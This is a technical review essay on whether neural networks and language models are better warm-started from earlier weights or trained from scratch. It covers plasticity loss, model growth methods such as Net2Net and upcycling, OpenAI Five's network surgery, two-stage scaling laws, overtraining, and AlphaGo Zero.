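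It works less well in the harsher test of Lee and colleagues, where it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 70.4% to 77.1%. Adding augmentation and a penalty on large weights raised accuracy to 91.0%, close to the 92.4% of a fresh network trained with augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, the same combination reached only 37.6%, compared with 46.3% for the fresh network. The best setting there took 80% of each weight from its initial value and 20% from its trained one, so little of the earlier training was left. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes a variant called shrink-zero-perturb, which is used to start a larger network from a smaller one.

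### DASH, FIRE and slow averages

Shrinking every weight by the same factor weakens useful features as much as memorised noise. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) describes an alternative called DASH, or direction-aware shrinking, which adjusts the amount of shrinkage according to how similar the direction of the weights is to that of the loss gradient. This should preserve weights that carry useful features better than those that encode noise.

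FIRE, from Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, works on the shape of each weight matrix instead. A matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and if a few directions dominate, the layer's features collapse. FIRE replaces the matrix $W$ with the nearest one that stretches all directions equally:

$$\widetilde{W} = W\,(W^\top W)^{-1/2}.$$

A matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1 would stretch both by 1 afterwards, but would still map each direction to the same output direction as before. A final rescaling keeps the layer's outputs at a suitable size. Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that moving towards such a matrix makes features less likely to collapse and units less likely to become inactive.

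In a test where networks trained on 10% of the images and then on all of them, FIRE gave the best accuracy of any method on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. DASH did better on CIFAR-100, where the network was a transformer, but applying it once took 69 seconds and 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.06 seconds and 55 megabytes for FIRE and 0.002 seconds and 27 megabytes for shrink and perturb.

FIRE also beat shrink and perturb on a language model with 100 million weights, which trained first on Wikipedia text and then on a broader mixture. Longer training on the first dataset made the ordinary warm start worse, but a complete reset was worse still. The harm from losing knowledge outweighed the benefit of restoring plasticity, so the image results don't justify discarding a pretrained language model. Han and colleagues tested no larger language models, and they let the network keep training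 on the old data in every experiment.

Lee and colleagues avoid a sudden reset by keeping two copies of the network. One trains normally, while the other holds a slow running average of the first copy's weights. Every ten epochs, the first copy restarts from that average. This method beat networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but shrink and perturb did better on Tiny ImageNet, where the warm start had done the most harm.

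### Learning rates and gradual change

Some of the gap may come from the learning rate used in the second round of training. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) trained ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then for 160 epochs on the full dataset. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 140 epochs on the small subset it had fallen to 1.4% of its initial value. A network that continued at this reduced rate ended up less accurate than a fresh one. When Pawlak reset the rate to its initial value for the second round, the gap disappeared.

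This fits the earlier finding that some learning rates close the gap. But Pawlak's warm-started networks trained on the full data for the same 160 epochs as the fresh one, in addition to their training on the subset. The result shows that the harm is reversible, but not whether a warm start can save time without that harm. Resetting the learning rate may also fail to repair damage limited to some categories. In another experiment, Pawlak corrupted the images of only some categories during the first round. After later training on clean images, overall accuracy stayed high, but the network still confused those categories with others, and resetting the learning rate helped less.

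Liu and Mou argue that standard tests exaggerate plasticity loss because they switch tasks abruptly. In their random-label experiment, they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, and accuracy on the training data stayed nearly perfect. Larger steps preserved less of that accuracy. Their explanation is that a small change to the task moves the basin in the loss landscape only slightly, so the weights can follow it. Gradual change helps most with the inability to fit new data. It does not resolve the Ash and Adams puzzle, because the gap there kept growing even though adding 1,000 similar images at a time is already gradual.

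### When a pretrained network fails to recover

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* that, under some conditions, a warm-started network will almost certainly stay stuck for an extremely long time. Their model has two ReLU units, each active on half of all possible inputs. The first task rewards the units for pointing in the same direction, and the second for pointing in opposite directions. During the first task, the units become near-copies, separated by a small angle $\delta$.

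Only inputs that activate exactly one of the units can drive them apart, and these make up a share $\delta/\pi$ of the total. All other inputs push both units in the same way. Meanwhile weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, keeps shrinking the angle, so the useful inputs become rarer as training goes on. If each update uses $b$ examples and a step size $\eta$, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the weight decay, the expected number of useful examples in an endless run is only about

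$$\frac{b\,\delta}{\pi\,\kappa\,\eta}.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, this is 0.06 for one example per update and about 4 for 64 examples. In simulations, the network recovered in 8% of runs with one example per update and 94% with 64, so a larger batch can allow a network to recover when more training time can't.

Longer pretraining made recovery less likely. Zhao and colleagues took 64 starting points from a region that contains about 1% of random initialisations, and gave each network 200,000 updates on the second task to recover. All 64 networks recovered when they had been pretrained for 100,000 updates on the first task, but only 20 did after 300,000 updates of pretraining and 7 after 400,000. Networks trained with the exact average gradient over all inputs recovered every time, so a theory based on average gradients would have predicted no lasting problem.

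Counting inactive units would also have failed to reveal the problem, because both units stay active on half the inputs. Weight decay, a standard way to limit growing weights, keeps these networks stuck. Without it on the second task, more and more runs eventually recovered. In a wider network, other units might learn the new task instead, and Zhao and colleagues leave open when near-copies would hold back a network of realistic size.

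## Fitting trained weights into a larger network

The near-copies that trapped the networks of Zhao and colleagues arose by accident during training. Developers also make copies on purpose when they build a larger network from the weights of a smaller trained one, a practice known as *model growth*. The small network's weights fill only part of the larger one, so the developer has to choose the rest. Random values are risky because, as Berner and colleagues point out, new random units feed noise into the old ones. This noise makes the network perform badly and produces large gradients that can destroy what it has learned.

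### Copying a unit without changing the output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, chose the new weights so that the larger network $g$ starts with exactly the same outputs as the trained network $f$:

$$g(x;\theta') = f(x;\theta) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output receives the inputs 1 and 2. The first hidden unit adds 1 to the output. The second has incoming weights of 0.5 and 1, so it computes $0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 2.5$. Its outgoing weight is 0.8, so it adds $2.5 \times 0.8 = 2$, and the network's output is 3.

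To widen the network, the developer copies the second unit along with its incoming weights. The copy computes 2.5, as the original does, and the two will match on any other input. If both units kept the outgoing weight of 0.8, they would add 4 to the output instead of 2. The developer therefore halves each outgoing weight to 0.4, which gives $2.5 \times 0.4 + 2.5 \times 0.4 = 2$ and restores the output of 3. With more copies, the developer divides the original outgoing weight by the total number of identical units.

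The new unit is useless until something makes it differ from the old one. Suppose the output is too high, the gradient at the output is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the unit's value, 2.5, so both weights fall from 0.4 to 0.15. The gradients for the incoming weights are 0.4 and 0.8, so those weights fall to 0.46 and 0.92 in both units. The two units are still identical and will stay identical after every later step, so the network's three hidden units can compute only what two could.

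Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to every copy except the first. If one incoming weight of the copy is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the copy computes 2.51 and the network's output becomes 3.004. The outgoing weights now have slightly different gradients, so the two units can begin to learn different things. Training methods that randomly switch units off have the same effect without added noise.

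Chen and colleagues also make networks deeper by inserting a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. Each new unit copies one unit below it with a weight of 1 and ignores the others. This works with ReLU units because their outputs are never negative, so a second ReLU leaves them as they are. It fails with some other units, such as the logistic sigmoid, which would alter the copied values.

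In a test on ImageNet, most layers of the small network had about 30% as many weights as those of the large one. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps, while a randomly initialized network of the same size needed about 5 million. Widening the network didn't cause the loss of accuracy that Ash and Adams found, perhaps because the small network had already trained on the full dataset. The saving of 2 million steps doesn't count the small network's training, so it benefits only someone who already has a trained small network.

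### Repeated layers

Language models consist of many layers of the same shape, so a developer can deepen a model by repeating its layers. *Stacking* repeats the whole sequence, so that layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Duplicating each layer in place instead gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Both methods usually change the output, because the model now applies each layer's transformation twice.

*Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) grew a model from 3 billion to 6 billion weights to compare stacking layers with duplicating them in place. In a well-trained model, the average size of the weights tends to rise from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking puts a copy of the first layer directly after the last, so the average size drops suddenly, by about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers, and further training has to repair this break. Duplicating layers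 in place keeps the rise smooth, and it led to lower loss and higher accuracy than stacking.

The advantage appeared only once the small model had trained on more than about 20 tokens per weight, counting only the weights it uses for any one token. Before that, the layers had not developed the pattern, and the two methods performed about equally well. This may explain why earlier research favoured stacking, since much of it grew models after only brief training.

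### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

A *mixture of experts* replaces some of a model's layers with several parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. In the notation of NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the output is

$$\sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}(p(x))} p_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $p_i$ is the weight the router gives it. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, so its cost per token is much lower than its size suggests.

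Converting a dense model into a mixture of experts is called *upcycling*. In the simplest version, every expert starts as a copy of the same dense layer. If the mixing weights for the selected experts add up to 1, the output doesn't change, because the experts' outputs are identical. NVIDIA's software also supports smaller experts. In its example, it splits a layer into two halves whose outputs add up to the original output, then duplicates each half to make four experts. It copies the router's weights in a matching pattern, so the top two experts always include one copy of each half and the converted model initially produces the same output as the dense model.

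Copied experts need noise for the same reason as copied units. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of experts in an existing mixture, adding noise with 1% of the original weights' spread raised average test accuracy by about one point over exact copies. New experts with random weights did much worse. Conversions from dense models use far more noise, often above 50%, because the router starts with random weights and can't yet separate the experts.

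*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) calls growth an "open secret" that many laboratories use but few explain. One public example it cites is Qwen1.5-MoE, which began as a dense model with 1.8 billion weights and matched 7-billion-weight dense models with about a quarter of the training compute. Shravan's own project grew a 1.78-billion-weight dense model into a 120-billion-weight mixture of experts on a single machine with eight chips. It was not a controlled experiment, and Shravan reports losses instead of benchmark scores, so the project is evidence that such growth is feasible but not of how much it saves.

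Wang and colleagues grew a model from 17 billion to 35 billion weights by duplicating layers, then to 70 billion by doubling the experts, using a trillion tokens in total. Its average accuracy was 64.2%, about 6 points above a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute, which excludes the compute used to train the 17-billion-weight model. They tested equal total compute only for growth from 3 to 6 billion weights. In that test, the grown models were about as good as those trained from scratch or slightly better. Growing very late made them worse, because too little compute remained for training the larger model.

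### Shrink, pad with zeros, add noise

Many growth methods are designed to preserve the small model's function, but *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* found this unnecessary. Its method, shrink-zero-perturb, adds a growth step, $\mathcal{G}$, to the shrink-and-perturb formula of Ash and Adams:

$$\theta_{\text{large}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{G}(\theta_{\text{small}}) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

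$\mathcal{G}$ places each small weight matrix in the corner of a larger one and fills the remaining entries with zeros. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, where width is the number of units in a layer. For example, a two-by-two matrix grows into a three-by-three one as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & -0.08 & 0 \\ 0.04 & 0.16 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \text{noise}.$$

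Without noise, the new units would stay inactive because all their incoming and outgoing weights would start at zero. Each unit would output zero, so its outgoing weights would get no gradient, and those zero weights would pass no gradient back to the incoming ones. A model grown from 32 million to 286 million weights without noise reached a final loss of 2.76. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 lowered the loss to 2.50, and the default amount lowered it to 2.46.

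Without shrinking, the old units' signals would be much stronger than those of the new units, and training would mostly adjust the old solution. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.4 generally worked best. Values near 1 left the old units' signals too strong, while values near 0 discarded too much of what the small model had learned.

A network grown with shrink-zero-perturb no longer computes the small network's function, but it recovered the small network's loss within a few steps. It then reached a lower loss than Net2Net in the language-model tests. Shrink-zero-perturb also beat HyperCloning, a newer method that preserves a language model's function. When both methods grew a model from 77 million to 287 million weights, the loss early in training was 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 with HyperCloning. The final losses were 1.67 and 1.69, so most of the benefit was faster progress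 rather than a better final model. On a simpler artificial task, Net2Net remained competitive when training was short.

### How far growth pays

The language models in these experiments had between 14 million and 1.2 billion weights. All had eight layers and grew only in width. The researchers trained the larger models on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight and compared them with models of the same size trained from random weights. The *growth factor* is the large model's size divided by the small model's. The table shows estimates for a model with about 135 million weights at successive points in a run of 20 tokens per weight. The limit is the growth factor at which the grown model is no better than one trained from scratch.

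| Share of the run's compute used | Best growth factor, shrink-zero-perturb | Limit, shrink-zero-perturb | Limit, Net2Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one sixth | 2.6 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| About half | 2.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| All | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

A limit of 1.0 means that Net2Net had no advantage at any size by the end of the run. With shrink-zero-perturb, a model could start from one about a quarter of its size and still finish with a slight advantage. At higher growth factors, the small model fills so little of the larger one that the initial weights are close to random.

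The researchers recommend doubling the number of weights as the safest default, because it is close to the estimated best value and well within the limit. The best value is less certain than the existence of a limit, because they tested few growth factors below 2. For a model with 287 million weights, the final estimate of the limit was 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

The advantage also depends on how long the larger model trains. The researchers fitted curves relating loss to model size and training data for models grown to roughly twice their original size. The gain was clearest below 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the ratio that uses compute most efficiently, and faded above that. Many developers train for much longer. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model, for example, was pretrained on about 170 tokens per weight. The experiments stopped at 30, so they don't show what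 happens at 170, but the trend favours training from scratch.

These results again leave out the compute used to train the small model. When the researchers included it for the 287-million-weight target, the final limit fell from 4.6 to 1, so training from scratch was at least as good at every growth factor. Training a small model just to grow it therefore offers no advantage, at least with this method and at this scale. The gains also shrink when the small model has trained for very long, according to Liew and Kato's two-stage scaling law, which the paper cites.

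### Surgery on OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues transferred OpenAI Five's weights twenty-odd times, about once every two weeks, and called these transfers "surgery". Each time, they changed the network or its inputs while trying to preserve the network's skill.

When the agent needed a new input, such as the time until certain creatures would appear, the team connected it with weights of zero. The network ignored the input at first, but training could change those weights if the information was useful. To add hidden units to an ordinary layer, the team gave them random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The new units didn't affect the output at first, but they computed different values, so their outgoing weights had different gradients without any added noise.

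The largest operation, in August 2018, was harder. The team doubled the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the total number of weights from about 44 million to 157 million. Because this layer feeds its output back into itself at the next moment of play, new random weights would disturb the old units. Setting the new weights to zero would avoid this but leave the new units identical to one another. The team used small random weights and chose the largest scale that did not noticeably reduce the agent's skill.

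When the team gave the agent control of "buyback" all at once, which hand-written rules had controlled before, the agent used it badly and changed its whole strategy in response. The team found it safer to enable new actions in a small share of games and slowly raise that share to 100%. After each operation, they also kept the learning rate at zero for several hours while the optimiser's running averages adjusted to the new network.

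Surgery could add parts to the network but could rarely remove them, so the team set obsolete inputs to constant values. One abandoned experiment left 128 learned numbers in the network. A team member later found that replacing them with zeros made the agent win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Training had never produced this improvement, and the team could not explain why zeros helped when random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse.

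### What Rerun can and cannot show

After beating the world champions, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from random weights in the final version of the environment. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. The original had used 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months, about five times as much. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it.

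Berner and colleagues used Rerun to estimate how much time surgery had saved. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this comparison naive and say they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart. But Rerun used settings that the team had spent ten months working out, so earlier restarts might have taken longer to reach the same skill. The estimate supports the claim that surgery saved a lot of time, but the 30-month figure is rough.

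The fivefold difference in compute also reflects more than the reuse of old weights, because the original's total includes failed experiments and training on older versions of the game. Both totals cover only the chips that updated the weights, which accounted for roughly 30% of spending. The comparison does show that once the environment and design were settled, an agent trained from scratch could surpass the old one with much less compute. However, the team could not have started with Rerun, because they developed its design while training the original.

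Berner and colleagues report that the original agent levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was trained from scratch. That resembles the loss of plasticity in smaller networks, but two runs can't establish the cause. Rerun also had a simpler training schedule, and its learning rate ended at $5\times10^{-6}$, whereas the original's fell to $10^{-6}$. Pawlak's image classifiers also did worse when they continued at a low learning rate, so the settings may explain part of the gap. Separating the two explanations would have required a third agent with the old weights and Rerun's schedule.

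The original's long history may have helped it cope with Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where either team can pick it up. Rerun's agents lost skill when they began using the item, but they kept improving when the researchers repeated the experiment with it banned. The original had encountered the item only after its training had shifted from rewarding each character separately to rewarding the team as a whole. Berner and colleagues suspect that this order protected it, because losing such a valuable item makes individual rewards harder to predict.

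## When training from scratch ends up ahead

Rerun overtook the original OpenAI Five, but two runs of one video game can't show how often training from scratch ends up ahead or how much training that takes. Small language models offer better evidence because researchers can train hundreds of them and change one quantity at a time. In small models with plenty of Python to train on, Hernandez and colleagues saw *ossification*, an early sign that pretraining can end up hurting performance. They did not work out how the effect grows with the length of pretraining.

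### A law for two stages of training

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 runs. They pretrained models with 15 million to 1 billion weights on general web text and saved copies after different amounts of training. From each copy they either continued on code or mathematics, or enlarged the model and continued on web text. For a model of a given size, the final loss followed

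$$L(D_1, D_2) = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \ln D_1} + E.$$

Here $D_1$ is the number of tokens in pretraining and $D_2$ the number in the continuation. $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and $A$ sets the overall scale. Because of the factor $D_1^{-\alpha_1}$, longer pretraining gives a lower loss when the continuation begins. The exponent $-\alpha_2$ describes the ordinary fall in loss during the continuation. The term $\alpha_3 \ln D_1$ is positive and grows with $D_1$, which brings the exponent closer to zero, so each new token lowers the loss by less.

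For models doubled in size by stacking their layers, a fit across all model sizes gave $\alpha_1 = 0.087$, $\alpha_2 = 0.119$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.003$. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, $\ln D_1$ is about 23, so the loss falls with $D_2$ at a rate of $0.119 - 0.003 \times 23 = 0.050$. The table repeats this calculation for longer pretraining. The last column shows how many times longer the continuation must be to cut the data-dependent part of the loss by 10%.

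| Pretraining tokens | Rate of progress, $\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 \ln D_1$ | Lengthening needed for a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.050 | 8 times |
| 100 billion | 0.043 | 12 times |
| 1 trillion | 0.036 | 18 times |

The base models in the experiments were trained on at most about 74 billion tokens, so the table's lower rows are extrapolations. All its numbers are also rough, because the paper gives $\alpha_3$ to only one digit. The ordering is more certain, since any positive $\alpha_3$ produces it. Continued pretraining on code was affected much less than growth was. Its $\alpha_3$ was 0.001, so increasing pretraining from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens would lower the rate only from 0.103 to 0.098.

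Barnett's transfer formula has no term linking the two stages. Liew and Kato tested a law of the same form on their own data. For models grown by stacking, its typical error on held-out runs was 0.0077, compared with 0.0028 for the law above. For models switched to code data, the errors were 0.0022 and 0.0016. The evidence that pretraining slows later learning is therefore much stronger for growing a model than for changing its data.

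It is unclear why the slowdown should follow a logarithm. Liew and Kato offer a toy model in which the features to be learned form a tree that splits $k$ ways at every level, with rarer features deeper down. Learning then proceeds at a rate of $\lambda/\ln k$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. If pretraining multiplies the number of branches by $D_1^{\delta}$, the rate becomes $\lambda/(\ln k + \delta \ln D_1)$, which falls roughly linearly with $\ln D_1$ as long as the change is small. But the extra branching is an assumption that nobody has observed in a real network. Liew and Kato did observe that models with longer pretraining had larger gradients during continued training. The size of the weights, which is often suspected of causing loss of plasticity, showed no clear trend.

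### Which crossovers anyone has seen

Liew and Kato compared a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion weights with a 1-billion-weight model trained from scratch, counting only the tokens the grown model used after growth. With little further training, the grown model was ahead no matter how long its base model had been trained. With larger token budgets, the grown model's loss flattened and the model trained from scratch overtook it. Measured losses and fitted curves both support this.

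They also estimated when a model trained from scratch would catch up with a grown one whose two training stages were equally long. For a base model with 100 billion weights, they put this point at about 13 trillion tokens per stage. A fresh model trained on 13 trillion tokens would match a grown one trained on 26 trillion across both stages, so the original pretraining would have contributed nothing. The estimate is for a model about a hundred times larger than any they trained.

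The law also makes a stranger prediction about two base models that differ only in how long they trained. Rearranging the formula gives

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 \ln D_2}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2} + E,$$

so once $\ln D_2$ exceeds $\alpha_1/\alpha_3$, the exponent on $D_1$ turns positive and extra pretraining makes the final model *worse*. The published coefficients put this point at about 4 trillion tokens of further training. Rounding in $\alpha_3$ alone would allow anything from 60 billion to a quadrillion, so the coefficients are no help in locating it.

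To look for the reversal, Liew and Kato doubled a 15-million-weight model and trained it on up to 28 billion tokens, a very large amount for its size. After 18 billion tokens, the version with the least pretraining had a loss of 3.056 and the one with the most had 3.064, as the law predicts. After 28 billion, the order had switched back, with losses of 3.056 and 3.054. Repeat runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.004 to 0.006, so these results can't establish whether the reversal is real. In the 1-billion-weight model, the advantage of the longest-pretrained base over the shortest shrank from 0.008 to 0.004 as further training increased from 148 to 258 billion tokens, but it never disappeared. The curves do converge, but it is still unknown whether they cross.

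### One language against four hundred

A developer who wants a model for a single language can start from a multilingual one or train a new one from scratch. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two options for eight languages, using models with 2 billion weights. The multilingual checkpoint had been trained on 420 languages, with English making up 5% of the data and each of the other tested languages 1.4%. Models that started from this checkpoint were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, or roughly 70 to 140 tokens per weight.

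This comparison favors the checkpoint because the count leaves out the checkpoint's own training, which was a trillion tokens according to the paper's appendix (the main text has a billion, which looks like an error). A model trained from scratch on only one language, and on far less text in total, still finished ahead. Longpre and colleagues don't know why the crossover comes sooner in some languages than in others. English pretraining converged fastest even though the multilingual checkpoint had seen more English than any other language, so the checkpoint's familiarity with a language explains at most part of the difference.

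They also fitted the computation $C$ at which a fresh model with $N$ weights draws level:

$$C \approx 1.1 \times 10^{6}\, N^{1.65}.$$

The paper prints two values for the constant, and this one agrees with the measured crossovers. Assuming six operations per weight per token, it puts the crossover at about 206 billion tokens for a model with 2 billion weights and 510 billion for one with 8 billion. A larger pretrained model therefore stays ahead for more tokens, but for fewer tokens per weight.

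By this formula, most developers do better with the warm start, since few can train on hundreds of billions of tokens in one language. Many languages don't have that much text, so training would have to repeat documents, which the formula doesn't account for. The crossover would also move with a different checkpoint, as Longpre and colleagues point out, because base models vary in their mix of languages and how long they were trained.

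### Catastrophic overtraining

Both of these studies used long continuations, but most developers who download a base model fine-tune it only briefly. For them, the concern is that the base may have trained for so long that even a short fine-tuning run damages it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. Afterwards, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

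Whether longer pretraining does harm depends on the test. When the same checkpoints were trained to answer questions about images, those with longer pretraining scored higher on that task but lower on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

All the checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published the following year, reports that models fine-tune better if pretraining never lowers the rate. Some of the harm in OLMo-1B may therefore come from the learning rate schedule.

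Springer and colleagues removed the confound by training models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt it. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more harm to models that had trained longer. Past a certain point, this fragility outweighed the added skill, so more pretraining gave a worse model after fine-tuning.

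They also prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose each layer has $d$ units, the noise has standard deviation $\gamma$ and the next feature has strength $\sigma$. Learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, which costs $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The change in the noisy network's loss is

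$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the break-even strength is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 removes 25 from the loss and adds 10, so it is worth learning. Learning one of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2. Since training picks up strong features first, it helps until only features weaker than 2 are left.

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for each model. This helps because a lower rate changes the weights less, but it isn't always enough. With tuned rates on six fine-tuning tasks, very long pretraining still hurt performance on the task in two cases and on the original web text in four. Lowering the rate further can protect the old abilities, but the model then learns less of the new task.

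It is unclear how far these findings apply to large models. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B declined somewhere above 2,000 tokens per weight. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes close to that ratio, but these experiments don't establish that the ratio is what matters. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that basins widen during pretraining, which should make models sturdier. This directly conflicts with the noise tests by Springer and colleagues, which found the opposite in much smaller models. The difference in scale might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that it does.

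### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

In all these comparisons, the model trained from scratch also learned from human text. A more radical argument, usually supported with evidence from Go, is that human knowledge is itself a limit, and that an agent that starts by imitating people will inherit their blind spots.

AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Maclean's, *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*). AlphaGo Zero was trained from scratch, starting with only the rules and learning by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat a stronger version, AlphaGo Master, 89–11. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard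 corner sequences that human players had worked out, and later came to prefer variations of its own.

The 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different search method. Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm but was warm-started from human games. However, it also used hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero did not, so the 89–11 result can't be attributed to the starting weights alone.

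Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to predict expert moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at the beginning and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network never got any reinforcement learning, so this result shows that self-play beats imitation alone, not that human data holds an agent back, as people often claim. An agent that imitates first and then plays against itself might or might not catch up. The Go results do establish that human games were unnecessary. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, notes that a later program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone.

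### Silver's bet and Sutton's

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, now wants to train agents from scratch outside games. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). It plans a "superlearner" that discovers everything, from motor skills to science, through its own experience. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, sum up the method in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." Stanciuc wrote in June that the company had no product. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark after the company's September hires, and its median forecast for a first technical result is November 2027.

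Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects most to developers training a model and then freezing it. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab, on the view that intelligence comes from experience gathered while an agent is running. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that whatever the agent has learned is an approximation it must keep correcting. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

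Oak Lab has at least published some of its method. The ordinary training rule uses a single step size and responds to every error, even when the error is pure noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own* describes the lab's alternative, NetworkIDBD, which gives credit only to signals that predict something. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern, while noise kept the standard method from learning it. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines Sutton's wider design, in which every weight has its own step size and the agent learns those step sizes too. The distant goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

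An agent that never stops learning always continues from its own earlier weights, so Oak Lab is in effect proposing a permanent warm start. Loss of plasticity and forgetting are therefore the proposal's central problems. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps reinitialising a few little-used units. Lee and colleagues found that reinitialising inactive units didn't help their warm-started image classifiers, but they measured accuracy on new images, so their result neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's claim about forgetting.

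### What games provide and most tasks lack

The main reply to the argument from Go is that Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, observes that games let researchers simulate and measure performance. The rules of Go provide an exact simulator that takes very little compute to run, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games without real-world risk. Every game also has a winner, which gives a clear score.

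Tasks like repairing a company's software or advising a patient have neither a perfect simulator nor a fixed rule for scoring the result. A program can simulate the code but not the people who will use it. A learner can exploit any gap between the simulator and reality, or between the score and what people wanted, so even a perfect simulator would not make up for a wrong score.

Self-play also solves the problem of how to start learning. Even when two Go agents play at random, one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the first game onwards. A language agent with random weights has no such help. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token command is about 1 in $10^{47}$. Many different commands might earn a reward, but far too few to offset those odds. A simulator could offer easier tasks first and reward small steps, but somebody has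 to design those tasks, which brings human knowledge back into training.

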